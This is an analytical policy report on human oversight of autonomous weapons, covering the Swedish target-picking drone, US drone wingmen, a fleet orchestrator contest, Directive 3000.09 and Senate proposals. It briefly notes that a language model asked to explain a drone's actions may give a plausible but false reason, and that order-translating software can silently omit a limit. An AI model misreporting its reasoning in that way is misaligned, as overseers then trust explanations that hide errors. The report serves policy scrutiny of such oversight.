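In a Swedish test in January 2026, the human decision came before the drone's launch. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported the test that September. The arms maker BAE Systems Bofors supplied the drone, and the start-up Scaleout Systems supplied the software. People drew the search area on a map, set the conditions for an attack and pressed a button. The drone then searched the area, located several possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest and dropped an explosive on it.

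Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the drone's search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320. A pilot stood by to take over but did not need to. The radio link stayed up throughout, so the pilot could have stopped the attack, but the drone did all its processing on board and did not need the link. In combat, an enemy could jam the link, and the attack would go ahead with the pilot unable to stop it. Nobody had yet ordered the system or used it in combat.

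The table compares the operator's position in this kind of attack with the two kinds described earlier.

| Attack | What the operator judges | Last chance to call it off | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flown by hand | The target on the screen, throughout the dive | Just before impact, if the link holds | The drone crashes or coasts on |
| Locked on by the operator | The target on the screen, before lock-on | Just before impact, if the link holds and the software allows it | The drone flies on to the chosen target |
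| Sent to search an area | The area and the type of target, before launch | The launch, or later if the link holds | The drone can still choose a target and strike |

Judging a target before launch can be as good as judging it during the attack. Ukraine's long-range drones attack fixed sites such as oil refineries, and an operator of one type, the Lyutyi, told CSIS that he usually receives a 15- to 20-page analysis of the target and the route beforehand. Analysts can spend days on such a document, using satellite images and without being under fire. Because the site is fixed, it will still be the same target when the drone arrives.

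An area that people and vehicles can enter, such as the wood that Makar's grenade launchers sweep, is different because what is in it can change during a mission. A car travelling at 50 km/h would cover more than four kilometres in the 320 seconds of the Swedish mission. This hardly matters on a snow-covered test range, but in a populated district the operator would be relying on the software to tell an ambulance from an armoured vehicle.

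Fink and Westlake, who want NATO to adopt this kind of software, acknowledge that it depends on earlier information. They write that once drones enter contested airspace and their links begin to fail, there may be little chance to correct weak intelligence. They propose that NATO define how accurate, recent and well verified information must be before it can support such a mission. At Uruzgan, the screeners' doubts emerged over more than three hours, while people could still have acted on them. A drone launched into the area on the basis of the first report would have acted on mistaken information.

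Ukrainian companies are working towards the same kind of attack. One of them, The Fourth Law, wants pilots to be able to mark a point on a map and launch a drone that would fly there, drop its bomb and return in radio silence. As of late 2025, the New York Times knew of no drone in the war that automated every step of a combat mission.

### Wrong hits

Evidence suggests that guided drones hit the wrong things fairly often, but there are hardly any numbers. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank, said in December 2026 that Russia was using AI-equipped drones against Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv and that automatic target recognition still made a significant number of errors (UNN, *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*, 2026). CSIS reports that both sides use inflatable tanks and dummy guns to deceive people and software. Hitting one of these decoys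 is also an error, though it kills no one. CSIS adds that built-up areas confuse even sophisticated sensors.

Hit rates do not measure how often drones attack the wrong object, because a failure can mean anything from a flat battery to a strike on a civilian car. Jajcay's count is the most careful. He recorded a hit only when the drone reached the intended target, identified it correctly and exploded. Of all sorties, 43 per cent met this standard, roughly 37 per cent were lost to jamming and interference, and about 10 per cent reached the target without exploding. The remaining tenth or so includes crashes, misses and any attacks on the wrong object, for which he gives no separate figure.

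Even with better records, counts of civilian deaths alone could not show whether guidance software or human pilots make more errors, because some attacks on civilians are deliberate. The Institute for the Study of War concludes that Russian forces use FPV drones to harm civilians intentionally. Those pilots have a clear picture and full control, so having a person at the controls protects civilians only if that person is trying to avoid harming them.

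The attack also tends to destroy evidence of what was hit. A one-way drone destroys its camera when it explodes, and if the link fails during the dive, the crew never receives the last part of the video. At Borysivka a second drone filmed the explosion, but it remained unclear whether any Russian soldiers had been harmed. Without such footage, an operator may never learn that she locked on to the wrong vehicle, and so cannot correct her judgement the next time. The picture at the moment of lock-on usually does reach her screen, and units could save it with the time and what she believed the target was, then compare it with later footage from another drone.

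## US programmes of 2025 and 2026: drone wingmen and mixed fleets under one operator

The United States also wants one person to direct several armed machines, but its reasons have more to do with cost and numbers than with losses among operators. In the Air Force's programme, a fighter pilot has to supervise drones while flying a jet. A separate competition is for software that would let one operator direct aircraft, boats and ground vehicles from different makers.

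### A tablet in the cockpit

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), or drone wingmen, are jet-powered drones that will accompany crewed fighters. They could carry missiles, gather intelligence, jam communications or act as decoys. *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development* (Seck, 2026) reports that each costs about a third as much as a traditional fighter and that the Air Force eventually wants 1,000. In June 2026 the Air Force chose two US arms companies, General Atomics and Anduril, to produce the first two models.

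In early trials, pilots commanded drones from a tablet. Michael Atwood, a vice president at General Atomics, flew in a jet with a tablet and found it "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone use its weapons and keep track of a drone, according to The War Zone's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. In a single-seat fighter nobody else can take over one of these jobs, and the companies that ran the trials have questioned whether tablets are a long-term solution there. They use tablets partly because giving one to a pilot is quicker than changing the aircraft's software, according to The War Zone. A display built into the cockpit might work better, so Atwood's experience does not show the most a pilot can manage.

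In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command a single MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone that stands in for a CCA. An executive at Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-22, told Defense One (2025) that the test pointed to a future of "simple and intuitive interfaces in the cockpit". Seven months later an F-35 pilot commanded one drone of the same type by satellite. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*, the drone responded to the orders and sent back its location, altitude and velocity. A pilot can track a drone with those data, but would also need to see what its sensors had found to judge its target.

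### One drone, two, five or eight

Public statements about how many drones a pilot will control vary widely. The first figure in the table comes from The War Zone's *New Details On The Secretive Air Force Plan*, the second from Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the rest from the same magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*.

| Who gave the figure | Drones per pilot |
|---|---|
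| Early Air Force aim | Up to 5 |
| General Mark Kelly, head of Air Combat Command, March 2023 | 1 to begin with |
| Air Force leaders from 2022 | 2 to 5, with 2 the likeliest |
| Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank, late 2022 | 6 or 7 |
| Lockheed Martin's chief executive, January 2025 | 8 |
| Major General Joseph Kunkel, the Air Force's director of force design, January 2025 | More than expected; exact number classified |

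Kunkel said that fairly simple software had cut pilots' workload enough for them to use more drones effectively. He referred to testing and simulations but gave no figures for workload or pilots' mistakes. Lockheed sells the F-35, so it has a commercial interest in its figure, and a pilot may not be able to supervise eight attacks even if the jet can send commands to eight drones.

The ratio also leaves out the other people who control the drones. In the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* briefing, maintenance staff launch the drone, air traffic controllers or software handle it near the airfield, and command centres monitor it around the world. Several crewed aircraft may direct it during a mission. The drones are "battle managed" in teams, and nobody flies them in the traditional sense. This reduces the pilot's workload considerably but adds handovers, and at Uruzgan important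 doubts disappeared as information passed from person to person.

Some of the supervision could move out of the cockpit. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* recommends that command centres direct missions that need concentrated force, and in August 2026 the U.S. Air Force tried out portable command posts from five companies in Ohio. A controller on the ground does not also have to fly a jet, but Kunkel argued that an enemy is less likely to cut the link if the person in command is in an aircraft near the drone.

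### No stick and throttle

Anduril's prototype, the YFQ-44A, first flew on 31 October 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril’s CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*. Anduril stresses that nobody flies it by hand, even in tests. The aircraft carries out a mission plan, sets its own throttle and returns to land at the push of a button. An operator watches "on the loop" but not in it, a phrase that here describes flying the aircraft, not deciding to fire weapons.

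In an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base in California in spring 2026, airmen ran the YFQ-44 with a rugged laptop. According to Anduril's account in The War Zone's *YFQ-44 Fury Fighter Drone Wraps Contested Operations Test*, they used it to load mission plans, start the take-off and give the aircraft new tasks in flight. This arrangement should make it much less likely that an operator stops the engine with a misplaced lever, as the pilot at Nogales did, but mistakes can now be made earlier, in the mission plan or the software.

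On 6 April 2026 General Atomics' prototype crashed shortly after take-off. The autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to the company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The crash injured nobody but destroyed the aircraft. An operator could probably have caught the error only if the console had shown the calculated weight before take-off and she had known the correct weight.

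Breaking Defense reports that Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter purchases, said the response to the crash supported his policy of accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. It is better to discover such an error over a desert than in a war, but the policy works only if the Air Force corrects what testing reveals before squadrons depend on the aircraft. There is pressure to hurry, and one slide in the U.S. Air Force briefing reads "Schedule is sacred". In the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026), Helfrich says that an 85 per cent solution today is far better than a complete one that never arrives, though how good that is for oversight depends on what is missing.

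### What the pilot needs to understand

The pilots Helfrich watched at first wanted every bit of information and control over every detail. As they grew more comfortable, he told a panel, they began to say, "Nah, I don't need to see that" (quoted in Seck). This change could help, because a pilot as busy as Atwood needs a less crowded display. It could also be the start of automation bias, if the pilots have stopped looking at information that would reveal an error. Pilots who have mostly seen the software work correctly have had little chance to learn which readings indicate a failure.

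In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, Air Force Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey says that a person must be able to assess the inputs and outputs of the drones' software intuitively. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose Experimental Operations Unit is working out how to use the drones, wants to question the software after a flight, much as pilots question one another, by asking a language model what the aircraft did at a certain moment and why.

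Developers are still working on this. It would help pilots learn between flights but come too late for a decision in the air. A language model can also give a plausible reason that was not the real one. Jensen's unit would have to check the answers against the flight recordings, or pilots might trust the software because its explanations sound good.

Software changes make the drones harder to predict. In February 2026 a YFQ-44A began a flight under Shield AI's software and switched to Anduril's own without landing. The Air Force wants this flexibility so that it can replace poor software without buying a new aircraft. Jensen noted that the competing programs do not perform equally well, and Helfrich expects frequent updates. A pilot who has learned when one program tends to go wrong may have to start again with the next. The cockpit display should at least show which program and version is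 flying the drone.

### Who decides to fire

In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an inert air-to-air missile at a virtual target over the Mojave Desert, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator decides to release one. This fits awkwardly with General Dale White's statement, which it also quotes, that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

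This most likely means that a pilot approves a particular shot and the aircraft then performs the steps needed to launch the missile, which is management by consent. But a pilot could also name an area and a type of aircraft, much as people did before launch in the Swedish test, and leave the drone to fire when something matches. The Air Force could describe either arrangement as a human decision, so the promise doesn't make clear which one it means.

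The Air Force also says that the operator keeps command of the aircraft "at all times", but no one can guarantee this against a capable jammer. If a CCA holds its fire whenever the link fails, the Air Force would keep its promise about weapons, but an enemy could stop the aircraft from firing by jamming the link. The target in the July test was simulated, so the test could not show whether a pilot would notice that the software had mistaken an airliner for a bomber. At the ranges where such missiles are useful, the pilot will often be judging a symbol on a display, as the Patriot crews did.

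### From a spoken order to a mixed fleet

On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, opened a competition for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. The Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group were partners in the competition, which offered awards of up to $100 million. The orchestrator is software that sits between a commander and vehicles of many kinds. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), it should turn voice, text or touch commands into instructions the vehicles can carry out. Defense One (2026) described the contest as a sign that the military was looking beyond buying drones in bulk to the harder problem of commanding them together.

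Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then head of the Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted commanders to state their intended effect, limits, timing and priorities in plain language, without clicking through menus. Suppose a commander says, "Search the harbour, stay south of the breakwater and report before six." The table shows what the software would have to do and how each step could go wrong.

| Step | A possible mistake | How the operator could notice |
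|---|---|---|
| Turn the speech into text | Takes "south" for "north" | Reads the text before confirming it |
| Work out what the order means | Picks the wrong breakwater | Sees the search area on a map |
| Divide the work among the vehicles | Sends a boat that is short of fuel | Sees a fuel warning |
| Write instructions for each vehicle | Leaves the boundary out of one boat's instructions | Compares those instructions with the order |
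| Follow progress and reassign vehicles | Sends an armed drone after a fishing boat | Looks at the drone's video |

Scout AI sells an orchestrator called Fury. According to a company press release, Fury reads each vehicle's documentation and writes instructions in the format the vehicle accepts. The company says that when one aircraft finds the target, Fury redirects the others and arranges what they do next, with a person supervising.

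Speech is practical for soldiers because, as Breaking Defense points out, they want their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings, and most people talk faster than they type. However, software still handles speech less well than text. An operator who never looks at a screen will also miss the map, the fuel warning and the video that could reveal a mistake.

Language models introduce errors of their own and sometimes invent things. People familiar with the contest told Bloomberg that the military should restrict generative AI to translating orders and keep humans in the loop, according to DroneDJ (2026). This restriction is sensible, but a faulty translation can still omit a limit. If one boat's instructions leave out the order not to cross a breakwater, the other vehicles will still behave correctly, so the commander may not notice the error until that boat crosses it.

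### What the contest measures

The competition runs in rounds, or sprints, of increasing difficulty, and any company that fails a round is eliminated. Companies had until 25 January to enter, less than two weeks after the launch. Evaluators use live tests to judge whether each entry reduces the operator's workload and can integrate different uncrewed systems, according to ExecutiveGov. The software should also scale up, work with any vehicle, and let operators task, manage and understand the machines, according to *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the Pentagon's 19 November announcement. TechRadar had described the contest as lasting six months, but the results were still unpublished in November.

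The organisers want operators to understand the system. Donovan said at the launch that the human, as "the ethical decision maker", must always know clearly what the system is doing and why. But none of the public announcements mentions a measure of how well operators judge targets or how often they catch the software's errors, though the detailed test plans may include one.

Without such a measure, the wrong design could win the contest. Suppose operators need five seconds per order with one console and fifteen with another, because the second shows them each vehicle's instructions. Of ten mistakes planted by the testers, operators catch two with the first console and eight with the second. If the contest scored only workload and integration, the first console would rank higher. The evaluators could easily add planted mistakes, since they already put operators and software through live tests.

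A DARPA trial at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in October 2026 divided the work between operator and robots more clearly. After receiving a tip and satellite images, an operator sent four ground robots to look for enemy forces. One robot scouted ahead, two followed to support it, and one came over a ridge to survey the area. The robots moved and detected targets by themselves but waited for a person before a simulated rocket launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. The operator made the final decision, but the software had already selected what to show her, as with the ATLAS targeting aid. DARPA planned a further trial with serving soldiers in December.

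### One soldier, three warheads

In February 2026 the Polish technology site Chip.pl reported a Pentagon test in which one soldier supervised three small drones as they attacked three separate targets at the same time with live warheads. The site says this was probably the first documented lethal attack of its kind under one person's control, although it took place on a test range. The test was part of Swarm Forge, a project within the Pentagon's strategy for adopting AI faster.

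The soldier gave general orders and did not steer the drones. Each drone ran Nemyx, a program from the company Auterion, which the drones used to communicate with one another and organise their attacks according to set priorities. If a drone loses contact with the operator entirely, it continues its task on its own.

The effect on oversight depends on how the task is defined. If the soldier has picked a particular vehicle for each drone, losing the link has the same effect as it does after lock-on in Ukraine. If the task is to attack the most important target in an area, the drone may make a choice that the soldier never sees. Nemyx might also let the drones switch targets among themselves, as Russia's V2U drones do. After losing the link, the soldier would then not know which drone attacked which target.

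Simultaneous attacks also make a final check difficult, even with a perfect link. If the soldier needs ten seconds to look at each of three targets, she must finish with the first one twenty seconds before impact. A truck at 50 km/h travels nearly 280 metres in that time. Staggering the attacks by ten seconds would let her look at each target just before impact, although the later targets would have some warning.

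Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, called the use of live warheads a sign of historic trust in the system. His company sells the software, and a customer's decision to arm it does not show that it picks the right targets. Chip.pl's report does not cover what the soldier could see or whether anyone tested a stop command. Auterion expected the system to be first used in combat in Ukraine within months, with possible use by the US Army before the end of 2026.

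### A command and a career for drone operators

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. He wants a "high-low mix", in which large numbers of cheap autonomous systems support a smaller number of advanced weapons, according to Army Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will add its own command under the new one.

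The team preparing the command, Project Agincourt, set out its timetable in an internal memo. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists the dates:

- 4 December 2026: instruct the services on career fields for robotics.
- 31 December 2026: confer with Congress about the command's powers.
- 7 January 2027: nominate a commander.
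- 1 October 2027: have the command ready for its first operations.

The memo tasks the command with building affordable uncrewed forces while "winning the cost exchange", which in practice means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. Unless someone also counts mistaken strikes, an extra operator who prevents one appears only as a cost by that standard.

The new careers could still improve oversight. Patriot crews moved on before they became proficient, whereas a separate career would let people spend years supervising machines and learning how they fail. It could also give the services instructors, whom the Air Force's drone units lacked in 2020. But if training covers only how to give orders to a fleet, operators will have little practice in recognising a bad target or taking over a vehicle, and Bainbridge's argument about lost skills will apply to them from the start.

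Hegseth wants to test new systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. Testers could use decoys and actors playing civilians in exercises to measure how often operators miss the software's errors. Combat would add real jamming and fear, but a drone could injure or kill people it misidentified as targets, and a one-way drone often destroys the evidence when it explodes.

Companies that stand to profit are also close to the planning. Hegseth put SpaceX founder Elon Musk, Anduril founder Palmer Luckey and former House speaker Newt Gingrich in charge of Project Meridian, which MeriTalk reports will identify gaps in military capability and propose solutions. Anduril builds one of the CCA, and TechRadar names SpaceX as a contender in the Orchestrator contest. Musk and Luckey may bring useful experience, but their companies would gain more if the project found a shortage of autonomous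 vehicles than if it found a shortage of people to supervise them.

### Where the saved attention goes

The main argument for these programmes is that an operator who steers less can think more about decisions. RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a commentary by Richard Drake, makes the fullest case. Drake calls human attention the factor that limits how many cheap drones a force can use. He would have software handle navigation and keep the vehicles apart, while the operator sets objectives, authorises attacks and changes the plan. Small teams could then work from protected positions, with fewer people and antennas for an enemy to find. The commentary does not name Drake's employer, and companies that sell such software make similar arguments.

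Evidence from ground robots and laboratory tests supports the first half of the argument, that automated steering frees attention. Kunkel's statement suggests the Air Force will use that attention to give pilots more drones, since he gave lower workload as the reason a pilot could have more. In a hypothetical case, a pilot can spare 24 seconds a minute for her drones, and new software cuts the steering each one needs from nine seconds to three.

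| Drones and software | Time spent steering | Time left for decisions | Decision time per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, old software | 18 seconds | 6 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 2, new software | 6 seconds | 18 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 6, new software | 18 seconds | 6 seconds | 1 second |
| 8, new software | 24 seconds | None | None |

When a pilot has two drones, the new software triples the time available for decisions. Increasing the number to six makes the pilot as busy as before the software and cuts the time per drone to a third.

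The Air Force has a strong incentive to assign more CCA to each fighter. To use 1,000 CCA at once, it would need 500 fighters in the air with two CCA per fighter, but only 125 with eight. Its fleet of crewed combat aircraft has shrunk while China's forces have grown, and a drone that flies ahead can take risks that a pilot would otherwise face. In a war in which the Air Force is outnumbered, giving each pilot fewer drones to preserve spare attention could leave usable aircraft on the ground.

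But adding drones does not always give the operator more decisions. Drake describes a group in which one drone finds a target, another confirms it, a third strikes, and a fourth jams or acts as a decoy. The operator then has one attack to judge and a second view of the target. A second view helped operators in Porat and colleagues' tracking test. In the Swarm Forge test, the three drones went to three different targets, so the operator had more attacks to judge and no second view of each target.

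The number of attacks that one person must judge at a time is therefore a better guide to oversight than the number of vehicles. The Pentagon could cap simultaneous attack decisions per operator while letting the number of vehicles grow. Drake wants buyers to measure workload, how quickly an operator can re-task a group, and how quickly the system can take in new vehicles. These measures, like the published criteria for the Orchestrator, would not show whether operators had enough time to reject a bad target.

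## What the rules require of operators, consoles and crews

The main US rule on human control of weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from 2012. The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that the revision did not radically change the original. According to Breaking Defense, the text grew from 15 to 24 pages and added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group to advise on reviews, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

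### "Appropriate" judgment and who has to exercise it

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...", a phrase the glossary does not define. Because the rule concerns what the design makes possible, a weapon can comply even if its operator approves every target at a glance, although a separate rule requires her to use it with "appropriate care". The judgment can also be a commander's, so one who studies an area for two days and then orders a launch may have supplied it before any operator sees a target.

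Some weapons also need approval from senior officials, depending on how the directive classifies them. A weapon that can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated counts as autonomous, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected. Software may find, identify and rank potential targets, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target. The operator may also select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank is too general to count.

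The table applies these definitions to kinds of attack described earlier, as if US forces were carrying them out.

| Attack | Probable class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| An operator flies a drone into a truck by hand | Outside the directive, as a manually guided munition | No |
| An operator marks a truck and terminal guidance finishes the attack | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Software finds and ranks targets, and a gunner decides to fire | Semi-autonomous | No |
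| A drone searches an area for armoured vehicles and strikes one | Autonomous | Yes |
| A battery defending a base fires at incoming missiles unless its crew stops it | Autonomous, supervised by an operator | No, exempt as defence |
| A gun robot fires at people in its sector unless its operator stops it | Autonomous, supervised by an operator | Yes |

When the directive requires a senior review, three officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. At the second review, the officials must verify that developers have demonstrated that the console and training allow appropriate human judgment. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need, but cannot waive the central rule.

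A weapon needs a new review if its software, targets or surroundings change so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. The Air Force wants to replace the software in its drone wingmen often, so officials would have to decide each time whether the new software is different enough to need a review.

### What the console has to show

The directive requires consoles to be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by clearly indicating which actions the operators need to perform and which the system will perform. Consoles must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

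The first requirement addresses the kind of misunderstanding that led a Patriot officer to fire in 2003 when he meant only to ready his launchers. The second helps less when a drone has the wrong target, because a drone about to hit an ambulance can have a normal status.

Another clause of the directive requires technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can inspect and explain, but these people could be engineers who examine the software months before a mission. The directive does not entitle an operator to a second source of information while making a decision.

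The rules on training are more demanding. Each service must certify that its operators have learned to exercise appropriate judgment. It must also review its training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. If the services take these rules seriously, they would rule out the narrow drills that Hawley criticised in the Patriot force. The directive does not set a number of training hours or require operators to show that they can recognise when the software has got a target wrong.

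### No minimum time and no maximum number of vehicles

The directive does not set a minimum time for reviewing a target or an operator-to-vehicle ratio. Its time limit applies to the weapon, which must complete an attack within the period and area that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator, and if the link is jammed, it can only break off. But a drone that is still inside its permitted area and period can strike even when the link is jammed.

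In the earlier example of four drones that attack unless vetoed, the operator had time to judge only two of the targets. Her console could still satisfy the directive by showing what each drone was about to do and providing a stop button for each.

Fixed minimum times would have drawbacks. Ten seconds may be plenty for a lone tank in a desert but far too little for a truck in a village, and a minimum long enough for the village would make missile defence impossible. The directive also deliberately accepts some risk. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and explicitly not as avoiding all risk by never engaging.

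These are reasons against setting one number for every weapon, but the rules could still require each programme to state how long its operators need and to test them with the number of vehicles they will have in service. The officials who conduct the senior review could ask for such a test under the present wording.

Many programmes that raise the number of vehicles per person would never reach senior review. If the Air Force went from two drones per pilot to eight and the pilot still approved every target, the drones would remain semi-autonomous and need no such review, even though the pilot would have a quarter of the time for each one.

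### The exemption for defence

Autonomous weapons that defend people against fast attacks do not need the senior review either. The exemption applies if an operator supervises the weapon, the targets are materiel (equipment, not people), and the purpose is to stop an attack that leaves little time to respond or involves many weapons at once. It covers the defence of bases, vehicles, ships and aircraft that have people in them. The reason is the same as for Patriot's automatic mode.

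These weapons must still meet the central rule and the requirements on consoles, testing and training. By definition, their operators must also be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. But the limit to materiel may not protect people in crewed aircraft, which presumably count as materiel. Patriot batteries shot down two crewed aircraft in 2003.

A further exemption from senior review covers weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Its conditions are looser, since the attack need not be fast or large. It is also harder to justify, because a slow decision may lose only an empty robot boat rather than the lives of a ship's crew. The operator could therefore wait for a second look more often, yet the senior officials who might insist on this do not have to examine the weapon.

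### A targeting doctrine that foresees AI acting first

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised joint targeting doctrine, its official procedure for deciding what US forces attack. The Pentagon did not publish it, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy and described it in an article carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes today's systems as having a human in the loop who initiates actions, and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also suggests that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

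The first phrase could describe management by exception, but it is vague. "Actions" could include moving a camera as well as launching a missile, and a person can monitor something without the time or means to stop it.

The doctrine also warns that forces must avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", because the software can process intelligence at a scale and speed beyond human capacity. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting adds that automation does not replace human thinking. Another passage acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas that require unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not provide them.

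Commanders will find it hard to follow the warning about over-reliance while pursuing the doctrine's other aims, which include attacking targets sooner after finding them and increasing the tempo of operations. A commander under orders to increase the tempo will probably spend any time the software saves on more targets rather than on more checking.

AI could also help people catch errors. The doctrine describes software that would compare data from several sources to check whether information is correct. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated check against public sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. Shortly before the doctrine appeared, the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran. The strike killed an estimated 120 children. A map check might flag a school next to a target,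 but this would help only if someone then had the time and authority to hold the attack.

A Pentagon official replied to Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The reply is consistent with the new chapter, because the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future. But whether the reply is accurate depends on what counts as AI and as a critical decision. Patriot's automatic mode selects targets by itself, though the Pentagon could say that its older software is not AI.

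### The ninety-day deadline

Bloomberg reported on 8 June that President Trump had ordered the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). According to the article, a presidential memorandum released that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, so the deadline fell in early September.

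No replacement for Directive 3000.09 appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have changed the policy without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, but it may no longer be in force.

An update that changed only the definitions could change which drones need senior review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need updating because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Suppose a new version allowed an operator to select "all armoured vehicles in this valley" as a specific group. A drone that searched the valley and chose its own targets would then be classed as semi-autonomous and no longer need senior review, even though the drone, console and crew had not changed.

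### The Senate's six duties

Congress has been considering whether to put such requirements into law. On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to approve its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets US defence policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft was the committee's first attempt to regulate military AI and autonomous weapons.

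The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The draft would also write into law the directive's senior review and its standard of appropriate human judgment, and add duties that explain what the standard means. The table lists six of these duties and their practical consequences.

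| Duty | What the console or crew would need |
|---|---|
| Supervision | A display that follows the weapon during the mission, and someone assigned to watch it |
| Intervention | A stop command, a link to carry it and a weapon that can still break off |
| Manual fallback | Hand controls, and an operator who has kept up the skill to use them |
| Monitoring data | Information on what the weapon is doing and why |
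| Records | Storage for the data and logic behind each choice of target |
| Incident repository | A way for crews to report failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |

The committee took much of its text from two Democratic bills, one from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and the other from Senator Mark Kelly. Small Wars Journal reports that the committee adopted Kelly's measure on "ultimate human responsibility". His bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), spells out the duties in more detail, although the committee may have changed his wording.

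#### Taking over by hand

In Kelly's bill, the manual fallback is for when an autonomous system is degraded, jammed, deceived by false signals or under attack. It would help when the software goes wrong but the radio link still works. If jamming has cut that link, an operator could take over only through a fibre-optic cable or a second link that the enemy has not blocked.

The duty also conflicts with designs such as Anduril's drone wingman, which nobody flies by hand. If the committee's text became law in a strict form, the company might have to add manual controls, and the Air Force would have to train people to use them. Even then, an operator with eight drones could fly only one at a time by hand.

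Kelly's bill would address fading skills with a remedy similar to Bainbridge's. Operators would take regular tests in identifying targets, assessing threats and carrying out attacks by hand. They would also train without satellite navigation and with poor communications, and retrain when the software changes.

#### Data, records and near misses

The bill's requirements for monitoring data are broader than the directive's, because they cover the weapon's "decision logic" as well as its status. A console might show that the software classified a vehicle as a rocket launcher because of a long shape on its roof. An operator who can see that the shape is a ladder has a reason to refuse. But she needs time to read each explanation, which could lengthen the queue if she is supervising several drones.

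Under the bill, the records would include what the operator did, so investigators could see how long she looked at a target and whether she opened a second source before approving it. Without the tapes from Vincennes, Admiral Fogarty could not have checked what the crew remembered. A one-way drone would have to send its data back before impact.

The incident repository might produce the most useful new evidence. Kelly's version requires reports of cases in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody attacked it. Crews would report the bad targets they rejected, and the armed forces could use those reports to estimate how often the software is wrong. Crews would also report failures in how people and machines work together. The bill models the repository on aviation safety reporting and protects operators who raise concerns about a weapon or its console.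 Before the crash at Nogales, another crew had accidentally stopped a similar aircraft's engine in the same way and recovered. Later crews can learn from reports of such incidents if someone passes them on.

#### How much the Pentagon could avoid

Kelly's bill leaves large loopholes in these duties. All the design duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the requirements for supervision, intervention and manual fallback apply only "when appropriate given system design". The Pentagon could argue that supervision is not appropriate for a drone it designed to fly without a link, although operators have the least control over this kind of weapon. The Arms Control Association's summary of the committee text does not mention these qualifications, but the full text may include them.

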